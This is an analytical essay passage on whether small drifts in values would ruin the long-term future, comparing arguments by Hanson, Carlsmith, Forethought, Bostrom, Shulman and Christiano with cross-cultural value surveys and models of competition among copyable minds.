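Living people can judge one another's values by their own, whereas descendants whose values had drifted would have no unchanged standard to judge themselves by. No two people have exactly the same values, so each can ask how good another's ideal future would be by their own standards. If small differences in values ruin a future, the futures other people want should look nearly worthless to us. Hardly anyone feels this way about the futures their friends want, or even those strangers want. Either the fragility claim is too strong, or something about humans keeps their differences from ruining the future, or people are wrong to be so unworried.

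### An argument against all descendants

Hanson raised this objection in September 2025, on the day Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, he wrote that their arguments "prove way too much". He read the book as claiming that nobody can predict what a trained mind will want once it is powerful, and that joy and other valuable states of mind are so rare that training is unlikely to produce them. Hanson replied that selection and culture will change our biological descendants too. He divided all these changed creatures into a small group, "us", and a big group, "them". By the book's reasoning, we can't predict what they will want and they will be stronger, so we should expect them to kill us and should prevent them from existing. But the same reasoning implies that neither group will be happy, so he found it hard to see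 why anyone should care which survives.

He concluded that at least one premise must be wrong, and he doubted three. He thinks that joy is likely to be common and that a mind's history probably reveals something about what it will want. He also thinks people may keep influencing new minds for a long time, by rewarding some behavior and discouraging the rest, rather than losing all influence at the start.

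Some people told Hanson that AIs are different because they will change faster. He answered that culture also changes quickly, and that he saw no reason to measure change by clock time rather than by how much the creatures experience. Slower change does give people who still hold the original values more time to correct it, but speed makes no difference to how good the final result is. Others said that human desires are harder to reshape than an AI's. Hanson thought that culture makes humans quite pliable, a claim we can partly check with surveys.

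Readers of a January 2026 repost argued about his second doubt. Falk Lieder thought biologists could have predicted our taste for ice cream and artificial sweeteners. A mind with limited resources needs quick, crude ways to detect useful things such as ripe fruit, and these will also respond to new things that resemble them. Erich Grunewald replied that this doesn't explain poetry, chess or monasteries. Another reader quoted Maarten Boudry's point in *The Selfish Machine* that breeders selected dogs for friendliness and mostly got friendly dogs. It seems that selection can make some broad traits predictable while leaving much of what a mind will enjoy hard to predict.

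The objection is stronger against the book as Hanson paraphrased it than against Yudkowsky's 2009 essay, in which he condemned futures that don't inherit human morals in detail. Our grandchildren will inherit human brains and grow up among humans. Someone could therefore fear AIs and trust grandchildren, as long as the grandchildren inherit human morals closely enough.

### From other people to one's own later self

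In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith asks how close someone's values must be to ours for them to be a safe ruler of the universe. Having human values can't be enough, since Stalin had them. And extremal Goodhart, the usual argument for fragility, sets no minimum size for the differences in values that matter.

Yudkowsky and Soares's reasons for distrusting AIs also seem to apply to people. Soares expects the first artificial minds to be tangles of conflicting drives, with eventual goals that depend on exactly how they resolve the conflicts. Yudkowsky adds that failed predictions help correct a mind's false beliefs, but nothing similar corrects its goals. Carlsmith notes that people are tangles of conflicting drives too. Two people who both want to fill the universe with pleasure might, after long thought, settle on slightly different ideas of the perfect experience, and each might regard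 the other's universe as a waste. Many people also care most about themselves and their families, so what Bob wants for Bob may do nothing for Sally.

Taken to its extreme, this reasoning would make people distrust even their own later selves. Carlsmith calls this a deeper atheism because people who reason this way have no faith in anyone's values but their own. He does not hold this view, and thinks a great many people would do much better than a paperclip maximizer if they controlled everything. But anyone who fears AIs with values slightly different from their own, yet trusts humans with slightly different values, needs to explain why the humans are safer.

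Values have already changed enormously. Carlsmith explained in the preceding essay of his series why our gladness about this is poor evidence that nothing important was lost. Nearly every creature is glad to have its own values. We are glad that the ancient Greeks did not make us more Greek, and beings who wanted as much suffering as possible would be glad that nobody had changed theirs. A better test is what the Greeks would think of us after reflection. If someone could explain to Aristotle why slavery is wrong, and he came to agree, then its abolition was no loss by his own standards. Carlsmith suspects that the Greeks would be less horrified than Hanson supposes.

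### How similar people's priorities are

Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, used a survey in which people rated dozens of values as guiding principles in their lives, from −1 (opposed to my principles) to 7 (of supreme importance). They grouped the values into ten types and compared three sets of samples: representative or nearly representative samples from 13 nations, about 14,000 schoolteachers from 56 nations, and about 19,000 college students from 54 nations.

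The average rankings were very similar. Benevolence, which includes honesty, loyalty and helpfulness, came first in all three sets. Self-direction and universalism, which includes equality and social justice, came next, and power came last. The mean correlation between each nation's ratings and the average of the other nations' was 0.92 for the representative samples, 0.90 for teachers and 0.91 for students. Students in the six African countries fitted the pattern least well, with a mean correlation of 0.73. Black African teachers and students rated conformity highest and gave self-direction unusually little importance, though some of these samples had unreliable data.

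Stimulation, the type that covers novelty and challenge, ranked eighth or ninth out of ten in every set. This is only weak evidence against Yudkowsky's view that losing boredom would ruin the future, because people were rating what guides them in lives that already contain some variety. People can need something without considering it a guiding principle.

National averages also hide a lot of disagreement. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, combined three kinds of survey, covering 41,968 students and teachers from 67 countries, 42,359 people from 19 European countries and 84,887 people from 62 countries. They found more consensus than disagreement between countries, especially on values related to autonomy, relationships and competence. Smith and Bond (2019) report in *Cultures and Persons* that only 6% to 26% of the variation in ratings lies between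 nations, depending on the type of value. The rest lies between people in the same nation, though some of it is measurement error.

By these figures, the typical gap between two people chosen at random from different countries is only about 3% to 16% larger than the gap between two people from the same country. This doesn't show that people are alike, because the gap within a country may itself be large. But if the typical difference between a Chilean and a Japanese person were enough to ruin a future, the typical difference between two people from the same country would be enough too.

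People could also agree on abstract words but mean different things by them. *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* tested this by asking people in different countries for concrete examples of values. The examples usually varied more within countries than between them, and people could reliably match most examples from another country to the values they illustrated.

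Anthropological records show similar agreement about cooperation. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, searched ethnographies of 60 societies for moral judgements about seven kinds of behavior, such as helping relatives, returning favors, being brave and respecting property. Of 962 judgements, 961 were favorable. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where people admired open theft as a display of dominance. This is strong evidence that people nearly everywhere consider certain behaviors good, but societies that agree on what is good can still disagree about which good to give up when two conflict.

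None of these researchers asked people to judge one another's ideal futures, but the earlier illustration with four indispensable goods can give a rough idea of how much value such differences would cost. Suppose that the first person now gives the goods unequal weights, *w*₁ to *w*₄, which add up to 1. If somebody with weights *v*₁ to *v*₄ divides the budget instead, the fraction of value that survives by the first person's standards is

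(*v*₁/*w*₁)^*w*₁ × (*v*₂/*w*₂)^*w*₂ × (*v*₃/*w*₃)^*w*₃ × (*v*₄/*w*₄)^*w*₄.

Let the first person's weights be 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If the other person swaps the top two, 97% of the value survives. If the other person reverses the whole order, 63% survives. If people simply added up the goods, each would spend everything on their favorite, and the figures would be 75% and 25%. The numbers are invented, but the example suggests that differences in priorities like those in the surveys need not be ruinous, provided that both people care about the same goods. They might not, if they mean the same thing by "benevolence" in ordinary life but would build very different things in its name across a galaxy.

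### Surveys of changing values

Repeated surveys come closer to measuring drift itself. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, analyzed answers that 406,185 people in 76 countries gave to the World Values Survey between 1981 and 2022. National averages moved further apart on 27 of the 40 questions that the survey asked every time. The spread between countries rose by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 61% on whether euthanasia is justifiable, and 42% on whether children should learn obedience. In Australia, the share of people who considered obedience an important quality in a child fell from 39% to 18%, while in Pakistan it rose from 32% to 49%.

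The overall trend was much weaker than these examples. On a scale where 1 would mean that the spread rose in perfect step with time, the standardized effect was 0.17 when the researchers compared questions and 0.05 when they compared countries. Among the 33 countries with data from the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s, values were further apart in the second decade than in the first, but no further apart in the third. Neighbouring countries became more alike, and disagreement within countries rose in some and fell in others.

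Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) cites the same survey as evidence of a shift toward secular values and self-expression as countries industrialize. The two findings are compatible, because countries can move in the same direction at different speeds. Between 2000 and 2020, acceptance of homosexuality on a scale from 0 to 1 rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them grew by half.

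Attitudes may also change more than terminal values do. Forethought points out that two people can disagree about legalizing euthanasia purely because they expect different consequences. Euthanasia was one of the questions on which countries diverged most.

Individuals seem to change more than they expect to. In *The End of History Illusion* (2013), Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson studied the personalities, values and preferences of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. At every age, people predicted less change over the next ten years than people ten years older reported. In one experiment, people would pay $129 on average to see their current favorite band perform in ten years, but only $80 to see their favorite band from ten years ago perform now. Memory may exaggerate past change, which could explain part of the gap between predicted and reported change. Still, most people look back on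 a decade of change in their values without feeling that they have lost nearly everything. This is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, because they are judging by their current values rather than the ones they held before the change, which would be the right standard.

A more direct test would be to describe a future society with different values and ask people how good it would be. *Collective Futures* (Bain, Hornsey and colleagues, 2013) came close to this. In eight studies with 595 participants, people imagined society in 2050 after a particular change, such as legal marijuana, looser abortion laws or more powerful religious minorities, and rated how crime, technology, people's character and people's values would differ from today. Only their expectations about whether people would be warmer and more moral consistently predicted whether they supported the change. So people may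 tolerate a lot of change in their descendants as long as they expect them to be kind, much as Christiano did in his thought experiment about simulated aliens. But the studies measured support for policies, not how much of the future's value would survive, and a society 25 or 40 years away would still be fairly familiar.

### Agreement that ends at the extremes

In a 2018 passage that Carlsmith quotes at length, the blogger Scott Alexander explained why agreement about familiar cases may be a poor guide to unfamiliar ones. He calls the world of everyday moral choices Mediocristan. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who follow strict moral rules all agree there that giving to charity is good and robbing the poor is bad. This agreement is unsurprising, because people accept a moral theory partly for giving the right answers in such cases. In Extremistan, where people take their theories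 to the limit, the answers have little in common. Alexander jokes that the utilitarian would fill the universe with rats on heroin, while the believer would have everyone sing hymns forever inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone. He compares the theories to train lines around San Francisco Bay that share a track through several stations and then end far apart.

Imperfect correlation alone would not produce such a split. If two people's scores for all possible futures were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.9, and one of them chose the future, the other would on average gain nine-tenths as much as they would by searching equally hard themselves. Alexander's examples are meant to show that the correlation itself breaks down in unfamiliar situations.

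A real disagreement among philosophers is more convincing than the rats. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, with suffering counted against it, while negative utilitarians want only to minimize suffering. Carlsmith observes that they often think alike and even write for the same blogs. They would also support many of the same charities. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer to leave it empty.

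Most people don't follow any one theory that far, and would take the universe of drugged rats as proof that something was wrong with the theory. This habit protects them as long as they keep it, but it's harder to say whether they would keep it after thinking for a million years.

### Agreement after reflection

Forethought concludes that, even in reasonably good conditions, most people with power are unlikely to come to an accurate view of what makes the future good and also be motivated to act on it. If people's values differ dangerously now, careful thought may therefore not be enough to bring them together.

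People's agreement today is weak evidence that they share the same basic values. Nearly everyone wants health, wealth and freedom, but these are useful for almost any goal, and rival theories of wellbeing that agree about them now may disagree once everyone has plenty. People may also agree because they have reasons to conform. The Mormon church gave up polygamy in 1890 under heavy pressure from the US government, when its president announced a revelation, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

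Above all, people have done very little moral reflection so far. Forethought compares them to walkers who have gone ten metres from a common starting point. They are still close together, whatever direction each has taken. But two walkers whose directions differ by only five degrees will be almost nine miles apart after 100 miles.

Moral progress does not settle the matter either. We naturally approve of the path that led to our own values, and that path may owe a lot to who won particular wars or to what suited industrial economies. Many past reforms also happened because mistreated people protested. Chickens can't protest, and digital minds designed never to complain wouldn't.

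AI advisers could correct factual mistakes and present arguments nobody has thought of, but people might still ignore their advice. Forethought gives the example of someone who is buying their partner a birthday present and suspects that, after countless years of ethical reflection, they would no longer think their partner's interests deserved special weight. Few people would decide against buying the present for that reason.

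Whether different people's values would converge on reflection depends largely on whether there are moral truths independent of anyone's attitudes. If there are, people have something to converge on, but the truth may be so strange that they don't want to act on it. If there aren't, reflection starts from each person's own attitudes, and Forethought sees little reason to expect convergence. Even two classical utilitarians would have to agree on which physical structures feel pleasure, which of an enormous range of possible experiences is best, and how to reflect, including how much weight to give intuitions against simple principles.

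This is a problem for the common view that humans would converge with one another but not with AIs or aliens. Forethought considers that view less plausible than either of its rivals. If the target is very narrow, a shared human background is too vague to guide everyone to it. People would need something stronger to converge, such as decisive arguments or experiences that are obviously good to anyone who has them, and that might lead AIs and aliens to converge with us too.

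The argument is strong against precise agreement between humans, but people can preserve a good part of each other's value without agreeing precisely. Two people might agree enough that each would consider a future run by the other worth a fifth of one they ran themselves, and a future run by an AI worth a fiftieth. Greenblatt's guesses about futures run by other humans and by unaligned AIs roughly follow this pattern. The share of value that partial agreement preserves depends on the moral view, and on an easygoing view it could be nearly all.

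### People who never get the chance

People may seem safe to one another only because none of them has ever controlled everything, and Carlsmith thinks this explains a lot. Nobody knows what their neighbours would do with total power, and checks and balances exist partly to stop anyone from getting it. The same protection might work between humans and AIs, but only while power stayed divided and people who cared about good things had enough of it to protect those things.

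A reader replied to Carlsmith that if powerful beings with different values were bad for us in themselves, ordinary population growth would be bad for us too. Growth reduces everyone's share of power, yet hardly anyone would prefer a world of 800 million people to one of 8 billion. This is a good argument against treating every difference in values as a threat, but it relies on new people being about as strong as existing ones and having reasons to trade with them, as the reader partly acknowledged.

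People may also hold back because they have enough. Most selfish wants are easy to satisfy, so someone a billion times richer than today's rich would soon run out of ways to spend more on comfort. Forethought expects such people to spend more of their wealth on whatever they never get enough of. This could mean helping others, but also promoting an ideology, building shrines to themselves or collecting galaxies. Vast wealth might therefore move people from Mediocristan to Extremistan.

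Great wealth has not so far turned many billionaires into single-minded optimizers for anything, good or bad. Together they have about $16 trillion, which would earn roughly $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. But even the richest person today has limited power and can't, for example, control the resources of a star. If such limits are what has kept differences among people harmless, that record offers little reassurance about descendants without them.

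### Trade between value systems

People with conflicting values need not lose out if they can bargain. Forethought considers bargaining the most likely route to a mostly-great future if only a narrow range of futures would qualify. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia and a small minority wants the greatest possible total happiness. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority every other galaxy, and each would get nearly everything it wanted. Two groups could also share the same resources. If one cares about bliss and the other about wisdom, they could create beings who are both blissful and wise.

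Trade works best between people who want different things, so values that are nearly alike can be harder to reconcile. In Forethought's example, Annie and Bob both care about worship but disagree about which god to worship. Each would gain more from a deal with Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment, than from a deal with the other. Two groups that each want as many galaxies as possible for slightly different kinds of perfect experience may have almost nothing to exchange. The outcome for such groups depends mostly on how much each owns before the bargaining begins.

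Bargaining also makes threats possible. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture them unless an animal lover pays. On views that give suffering extra weight, carrying out even a small fraction of such threats could outweigh most of the good in the future. Forethought thinks that without such threats, trade would lead to a mostly-great future on most of the views it considers, the main exceptions being views on which value keeps rising in proportion to resources. MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at under 1% of what it could be. These arguments first raised his estimate to nearly 10%, and after more analysis he settled on 5% to 10%.

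In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse suggested that people who want the future to remain recognizably human might be able to strike a bargain with people who hope for radically different successors. The first group might keep part of the universe, where human values would continue.

But trade protects a value only while somebody holds it and has something to offer. Forethought's hopeful cases require a minority with the right values, perhaps as small as one person in a million. If values drift in the same way for everyone, nobody will be left to bargain for what their ancestors cared about. Such a minority would be more likely to survive in a society that divided power among several communities and let their values change separately.

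### Accepting the conclusion

A defender of fragility could say that people really are paperclip maximizers relative to one another, and that they haven't noticed because nobody has had enough power to show it. No survey can rule this out. But if it is true, a future run by other people with today's values would already be worth almost nothing to you, so further drift in their values could not destroy much more.

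The conclusion also seems to imply that people should grab as much power as possible. Forethought argues against this with a rough calculation. Suppose that nobody's values converge and that you have a billionth of all power. If the future is on course to be worth a hundred-millionth of what it would be under your sole control, and a lifetime of effort multiplies your power by a hundred, the future's value rises to about a millionth. If values converge widely, the future is already worth far more, and you would probably do more good by slightly improving the odds of survival or the quality of the future. People who are unsure which is true should therefore mostly act as though convergence is possible. This advice gives no reason to think that values will converge.

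Hardly anyone accepts the conclusion in practice. Parents leave money to children whose values they can't control, and people make plans for a later self who will want different things. These habits fit better with the view that human differences are mostly tolerable in the conditions people have known, though they don't prove the conclusion false.

### Minds the surveys never sampled

Everyone in these studies had an ordinary human brain, a human childhood, and limits on their money and time. Descendants might have none of these. Forethought imagines some people remaining basically human while others enhance their bodies, or upload their minds and modify themselves into a million different forms. The differences among people today are a poor basis for estimating how much such beings would vary.

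The reasons for today's agreement may also disappear. Schwartz and Bardi suggest that people rank values similarly because every society needs its members to cooperate with those closest to them, put effort into productive work, and satisfy enough of their own desires to stay motivated. Families teach benevolence early because groups without it would fall apart. Schwartz and Bardi call this explanation tentative, but if it is right, the shared ranking depends on living conditions as well as human nature. A mind that could copy itself whenever it needed a reliable helper, and switch off its own loneliness, would need loyal friends much less.

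## What competition among copyable minds would keep and remove

Competition tends to remove values that put a mind at a net disadvantage and keep those that help it win work or territory. A mind that could copy itself might lose its loyalty to friends but keep its honesty with customers. Yudkowsky, by contrast, imagines deleting a single human value and asks what would remain, as though all values were equally likely to disappear. The damage from competition depends on whether it removes the values a good future can't do without.

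In the 1960s the biologist Sol Spiegelman put RNA from a virus into a test tube with everything it needed to replicate. The strands no longer had to infect cells, and shorter ones replicated faster. After many rounds of copying, a stripped-down strand, now known as Spiegelman's monster, had replaced the original. Sotala (2012), in *Technology will destroy human nature*, feared the same for people. As technology removes constraints on minds, people will be tempted to discard the traits those constraints had made necessary, and anyone who refuses may lose out to someone who accepts. But a worker has to plan, bargain and learn, while the RNA only had to replicate. Without a model of the work minds would do, we can't tell which parts of them are dispensable.

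### An economy of copied workers

Hanson (2016) gives the most detailed model in *The Age of Em*. He assumes that engineers can make ems from scanned brains while other kinds of AI are still less than halfway to human abilities. AI has advanced too fast for that order to seem likely, but the scenario is still useful for studying what competition would do to minds that start out human.

A company can train one em (an emulated human mind) for a job and cheaply copy it a million times, with every copy starting with the same memories and habits. Today, a company that needs more good lawyers has to bid them away from other employers. In the em economy, it can run more copies of the best one, which is worthwhile as long as a copy earns more than its hardware costs. Companies therefore keep adding copies until wages have fallen nearly to that cost. Hanson expects almost all wages to be within about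 a factor of four of the hardware cost once engineers have scanned a thousand people and found a thousand useful adjustments to their minds. In a passage that the economist Bryan Caplan quoted on Econlib, Hanson adds that enough ems must be willing to copy themselves and that they must not organize to avoid competing with one another.

Workers also become much less varied. If two ems cost the same to run and one gets slightly more done, employers have little reason to run the other. Hanson calls all the copies of one person a clan, and expects the thousand most productive clans to earn most of the wages. (In the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, he says most ems would be copies of "the best few hundred humans".) A thousand people out of eight billion is one in eight million, so em society would start with the values of a tiny, very unusual sample.

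These ems might work 12 hours a day as they experience time, typically at a thousand times human speed. Spurs would do most of the work. An em makes these copies of itself at the start of its workday, and they end or retire when they finish a task, often after an hour. Spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three, presumably because nobody has to pay for their rest. When a spur ended, ems would think of it as a part of themselves they had chosen not to remember. The whole era might last only a year or two, but a typical em would experience that as one or two thousand years.

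### What ems would still care about

Hanson expects ems to stay recognizably human because brains are too complex to redesign. Engineers could make limited adjustments but would probably not remove any major capacity completely. The most deeply entrenched features should last longest, including those that support social life or that people share with most other mammals. Ems would still fall in love, keep friends and tell stories. They would tend to be smart, conscientious, agreeable and calm, because such people are productive. Most would have lived for 50 years or more, and he expects this to strengthen their attachments.

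Hanson thinks inclinations are more likely to weaken than capacities, and gives art, sex and parenting as examples. Children would be rare because one trained adult can be copied to supply any number of workers. Ems would also care less about leisure, travel and variety, and more about work, honor, hierarchy and religion, as farmers did compared with foragers. In *Fuller on Age of Em*, Hanson explains that most of the changes in values he considers come from changes in income per person.

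How poor ems would be therefore matters a great deal. In *The Age of Em* (2016), a review of Hanson's book of the same name, Bayesian Investor asks whether wages would be 50% or 1% above subsistence, and thinks Hanson hints at 50%. An em could spend a third of its pay on things other than staying in existence if the margin were 50%, but only about a hundredth if it were 1%. A taste for chess that an em could afford at the higher wage might be a serious handicap at the lower one.

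The three components that Yudkowsky considered critical would mostly survive. According to the Future of Life Institute, Hanson expects ems to think and feel just as we would. Their surroundings would be largely virtual, but their work would be real, and they could usually verify whom they were dealing with. They would sometimes agree to enter simulations that they couldn't tell from reality, but they would want reliable records of their history as copies. Their taste for novelty would weaken more, though not nearly to the point where they never got bored. They would have fewer kinds of products to choose from and would prefer peace to excitement.

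Critics doubted that competition would stop there. Caplan asked on Econlib (2016) why companies wouldn't mostly copy the most robot-like people, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life who serve their employers without complaint. Selecting one person in eight million can find very unusual temperaments, so his objection doesn't require anyone to redesign a brain. The blogger Scott Alexander accepted that ems might begin as happy, complex creatures, though he still gave their world low moral value. Hanson reports in *Age of Em Criticism* that Alexander feared later ems would focus only on their tasks and never let their minds wander, take breaks or socialize.

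Spurs already bring the scenario closer to that. Suppose an em works 12 hours a day, has 12 hours off, and sends out a hundred spurs to work for an hour each. Of the 124 hours that it and its copies experience, 112, or about 90%, are work, even though every spur remembers a life that included music and friends. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how competition could remove most play from the world without changing anyone's values.

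Caplan also asked Hanson to rate several futures from 0, the worst case, to 10, the best. In the answers published on Econlib (2016), Hanson gave a 2 to a future in which humans never build any AI and eventually die out naturally. He gave a 5 to one that reaches the em stage, or 4.9 if biological humans go extinct a year later. Caplan was appalled that imminent human extinction lowered the score so little. The em future scores higher because it has a better chance of continuing, so its score is little evidence of how good em life would be. We can't convert these ratings to Forethought's scale because 0 here means the worst case, not extinction.

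Hanson asks readers to try hard to see this world from its residents' point of view before they disown it, and he thinks most ems would be glad to be ems. Their gladness is relevant to how well their lives go, but it is poor evidence that nothing important was lost, as is our own gladness about past changes in values.

### Work without play, and then without anyone

Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) considers what might happen if competition went on longer. People enjoy humor, games, dancing and philosophy because of dispositions that helped their ancestors survive, and he sees no reason to be confident that those dispositions will remain useful.

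Bostrom argues that today's comfort depends on a temporary mismatch between what people want and what would give them the most descendants. A man who wanted as many children as possible would donate constantly to sperm banks, but hardly any men do. Births have been slow enough for the economy to outgrow the population, so incomes have risen. Uploads, his word for ems, could double their numbers in days. Even a civilization expanding in every direction at the speed of light would gain resources only roughly in proportion to the square of the elapsed time, whereas an unrestricted population can grow exponentially. Incomes would then fall until nobody could afford to copy themselves often.

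In one of his two scenarios, the fittest workers never stop working and devote themselves to improving "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". They are conscious, but their lives contain almost nothing worth experiencing. In the other, uploads start to hire modules to do parts of their thinking. An upload that rarely does arithmetic hires an arithmetic module when it needs one, then a language module, and finally an executive module to run its personal life. Those who insist on doing these things themselves, like people who knit their own cardigans, gradually lose ground to more efficient rivals. Eventually there may be nothing left except modules and vast combinations of them, none of which feels anything. The economy would be enormously productive but would benefit no one.

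This resembles the unconscious mind in Yudkowsky's third thought experiment, but nobody in Bostrom's story has to stop valuing consciousness. Each upload only has to accept a series of convenient services. The story depends on whether minds can easily be split into modules. If a mathematics module works well only with a language module that developed alongside it, the most efficient bundle may be about the size of a human mind. Hanson expects brains to resist redesign, which supports this for his own scenario of a year or two. Bostrom is asking about a much longer period, and he notes that human-like minds may be the best design only given the limits of biological neurons.

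He also considers the hopeful idea that play might survive as display. A peacock's tail signals strength because a weak bird couldn't sustain one, and people may write poetry or throw parties for similar reasons. But many such displays exist to attract mates, and uploads don't need mates to reproduce. They might also prove their qualities more efficiently by letting an auditor inspect them directly. Some extravagant displays also have no value in themselves, such as the public destruction of property at potlatch ceremonies in the American Northwest.

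Bostrom distinguishes two ways that minds that enjoy life could be outcompeted. They might run out of resources and die, or they might live on while their share of the world's wealth shrinks. Suppose they start with the same wealth as a group of tireless workers, but their wealth grows by 2% a year while the workers' grows by 3%. After 500 years, the minds that enjoy life are about 20,000 times richer, but their share of all wealth has fallen from half to under 1%. Bostrom would still call this a disaster because of everything the lost share could have been. Someone with an easygoing view might be quite satisfied.

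He does not predict either scenario. He wrote that we have no strong reason to think such a course is or isn't the default.

### Expanding first and living well later

Bostrom's pessimism depends on the assumption that enjoying life is always a competitive disadvantage. In a 2012 post on his blog Reflective Disequilibrium, Carl Shulman argued that this disadvantage could be almost zero for a civilization willing to wait.

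He imagined two civilizations that start settling an empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with rich, happy lives, and the Locusts only want to expand as fast as possible. The Eudaimonians can expand at nearly top speed and start creating happy lives once they have reached the last accessible galaxies. Their probes must carry instructions for creating those lives, but each probe already carries an AI, star maps and a huge technical library. The extra instructions might add a billionth to a probe's data and, since its mass also includes engines and shielding, slow it by perhaps a trillionth. At that rate, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind when the Locusts had traveled ten billion light-years.

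The universe's expansion is carrying distant galaxies out of reach, so the race ends before this delay matters, though in an infinite race it would eventually be fatal. Random change in the probes' goals is also a much smaller danger than in living things, because computers can compare redundant copies and correct errors. The Locusts would still take a large share. If the two civilizations divided the galaxies evenly and the Eudaimonians wasted none of theirs, the result could be half as good as a future in which the Eudaimonians had no rivals.

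Hanson agreed in the comments, provided the settlers had a great deal of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience. Another reader wondered who would pay to send happiness to distant galaxies, and whether the settlers would have to spend most of their resources on defense. Shulman thought it would be easier to raise support for probes that built something at the end than for probes that only made more probes. He expected the distances between stars to limit attacks enough for settlers to use at least some of what they had claimed.

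The argument seems stronger for probes than for ems, because a probe can store an instruction for a billion years without acting on it. An em that puts off friendship and music must live through the wait until its clan has won, and by then it may no longer want them.

In *Why might the future be good?* (2013), Christiano argued more generally that natural selection does not favor selfishness. Anyone who cares about the distant future has a reason to survive and gather resources first, whether they eventually want to fill the universe with happy people or with copies of themselves. Selection should therefore favor patient people regardless of what they want.

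This effect could be strong. Suppose everyone earns 5% a year on their savings. Impatient people own 99% of all wealth and spend enough that it grows by only 1% a year, while patient people own the other 1% and let theirs grow by 4%. After 200 years, the patient people own 78% of all wealth.

Evolution has not worked like this so far, and Christiano gave two reasons. Animals don't plan centuries ahead, so natural selection had to give them direct drives to eat and multiply. And neither parents nor charities can pass on their values reliably, because each child is a new person and each new employee brings ordinary human values. If future minds could plan well and decide exactly what their successors would value, both obstacles would disappear. Someone who valued freedom and diversity could make sure their successors did too.

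He expected the future to be much more altruistic than the present, because people's wishes for the distant future are less selfish than their wishes for next week. He guessed that, by his own values, a mixture of humanity's long-term interests would be perhaps ten times worse than getting exactly what he wanted, and probably not a thousand times worse. Like Greenblatt, he thought explicit altruists would create most of the value even if they controlled only 1% of resources.

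A commenter replied that this assumes people will build minds with stable values before their own values have changed much, and that such minds can survive competition with less scrupulous designs. Christiano put the probability of the first assumption between 50% and 90%. A later paper, *Should we expect the future to be good*, challenges all three premises of his argument and concludes that we should be deeply uncertain. Even if Christiano is right about patience, selection would preserve whatever the patient people happened to value at the start. In Hanson's scenario, these people might come from a thousand clans that employers chose for their productivity.

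### Minds that want nothing except growth

Carlsmith's *Can goodness compete?* (2025), a public talk, examines an assumption that Shulman and Christiano share, which AI researchers call strategy-stealing. The assumption is that someone who wants happy beings can copy everything a paperclip maximizer does to gain power, and act differently only when using the resources. If so, good values have no built-in disadvantage.

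Carlsmith separates failures of this assumption from ordinary wasteful competition. In an arms race, both sides would prefer smaller arsenals, so both would benefit from an agreement they could trust. He is fairly optimistic that better technology will make such agreements easier. But a locust, in his sense, values growth and consumption for their own sake. It would burn a galaxy to reach the next one slightly faster, and nobody could offer it a deal to stop because burning galaxies is what it wants.

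Good agents might have other disadvantages. They might refuse to lie, or avoid an efficient strategy because it causes suffering. They might have to protect fragile biological humans. They might also spend effort on keeping their values from drifting, while rivals who didn't care what their successors wanted would not have to. This last disadvantage makes value drift partly self-reinforcing, because the lineages that guard against it most carefully divert the most effort from competing.

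Carlsmith acknowledged that the locust example is a little unfair, since he could choose whichever rival would do best against good values, and real competition might never produce such a rival. But he also described a steady pressure toward such rivals, because a mind that comes to value power for its own sake may gain an advantage over one that still wants power for some purpose. Earlier models in which means become ends showed how much damage such a change can do.

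How much locusts could take depends on whether resources in space are easier to hold or to seize. One commenter put the chance that defense has the advantage at about 80%, and so estimated that letting locusts compete freely would lose about 20% of the future's value. The same commenter saw a roughly 40% chance that advanced agents could trigger vacuum decay, a collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state that would destroy everything it reached. If they could, even a small hostile group could ruin the future without winning a contest for resources.

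Carlsmith also asked whether a world of locusts would be as empty as people assume. Locusts would still have to build spaceships, solve new problems and keep learning. If any mind that can model itself is conscious, their world would contain a great deal of consciousness. It might also resemble an ecosystem, with ways of life that keep changing. Affection seems less likely to survive, because competition may reward cooperation between equals but gives the strong much less reason to be kind to the weak. He compared his uncertainty to people's mixed feelings about nature as it is now.

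The table compares these expectations. Bostrom's column describes what could happen in his scenarios, and Carlsmith's describes what might survive even in a world of locusts. Shulman and Christiano made few separate forecasts because their arguments imply that nearly anything can last if patient minds want it.

| Component | Hanson | Bostrom | Shulman and Christiano | Carlsmith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
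| Novelty | Weaker taste for variety and travel | Could give way to repetitive work | Lasts if patient minds want it | Might thrive as rivals keep adapting |
| Contact with reality | Virtual surroundings, but real work and real colleagues | Not discussed | Lasts if patient minds want it | Knowledge would keep growing |
| Consciousness | Kept | Could vanish as minds rent out their functions | Could vanish where nobody aims for it | Unknown, but may come with any self-aware mind |
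| Affection | Kept, with strong attachments | Love and friendship could stop paying | Concern for others gains influence | Cooperation may last, kindness to the weak less so |
| Play | Less leisure | Could vanish | Can wait until expansion ends | At risk as an inefficiency |

Competition would probably remove play first, and then some of the taste for variety. Most people would regret losing these, but Hanson's ems would have weaker versions of both, and would still have love, knowledge and conscious lives. On most views, that loss is well short of ruinous. Losing consciousness would be the hardest to make up for. Nobody knows whether unconscious systems can do the same work more efficiently, and competition protects consciousness only if they can't.

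### Small losses over many generations

Small losses can add up even if no generation sees more than 1% of the value disappear. At a loss of 1% per generation, judged by the original standard, 37% of the value is left after 100 generations and only 0.7% after 500.

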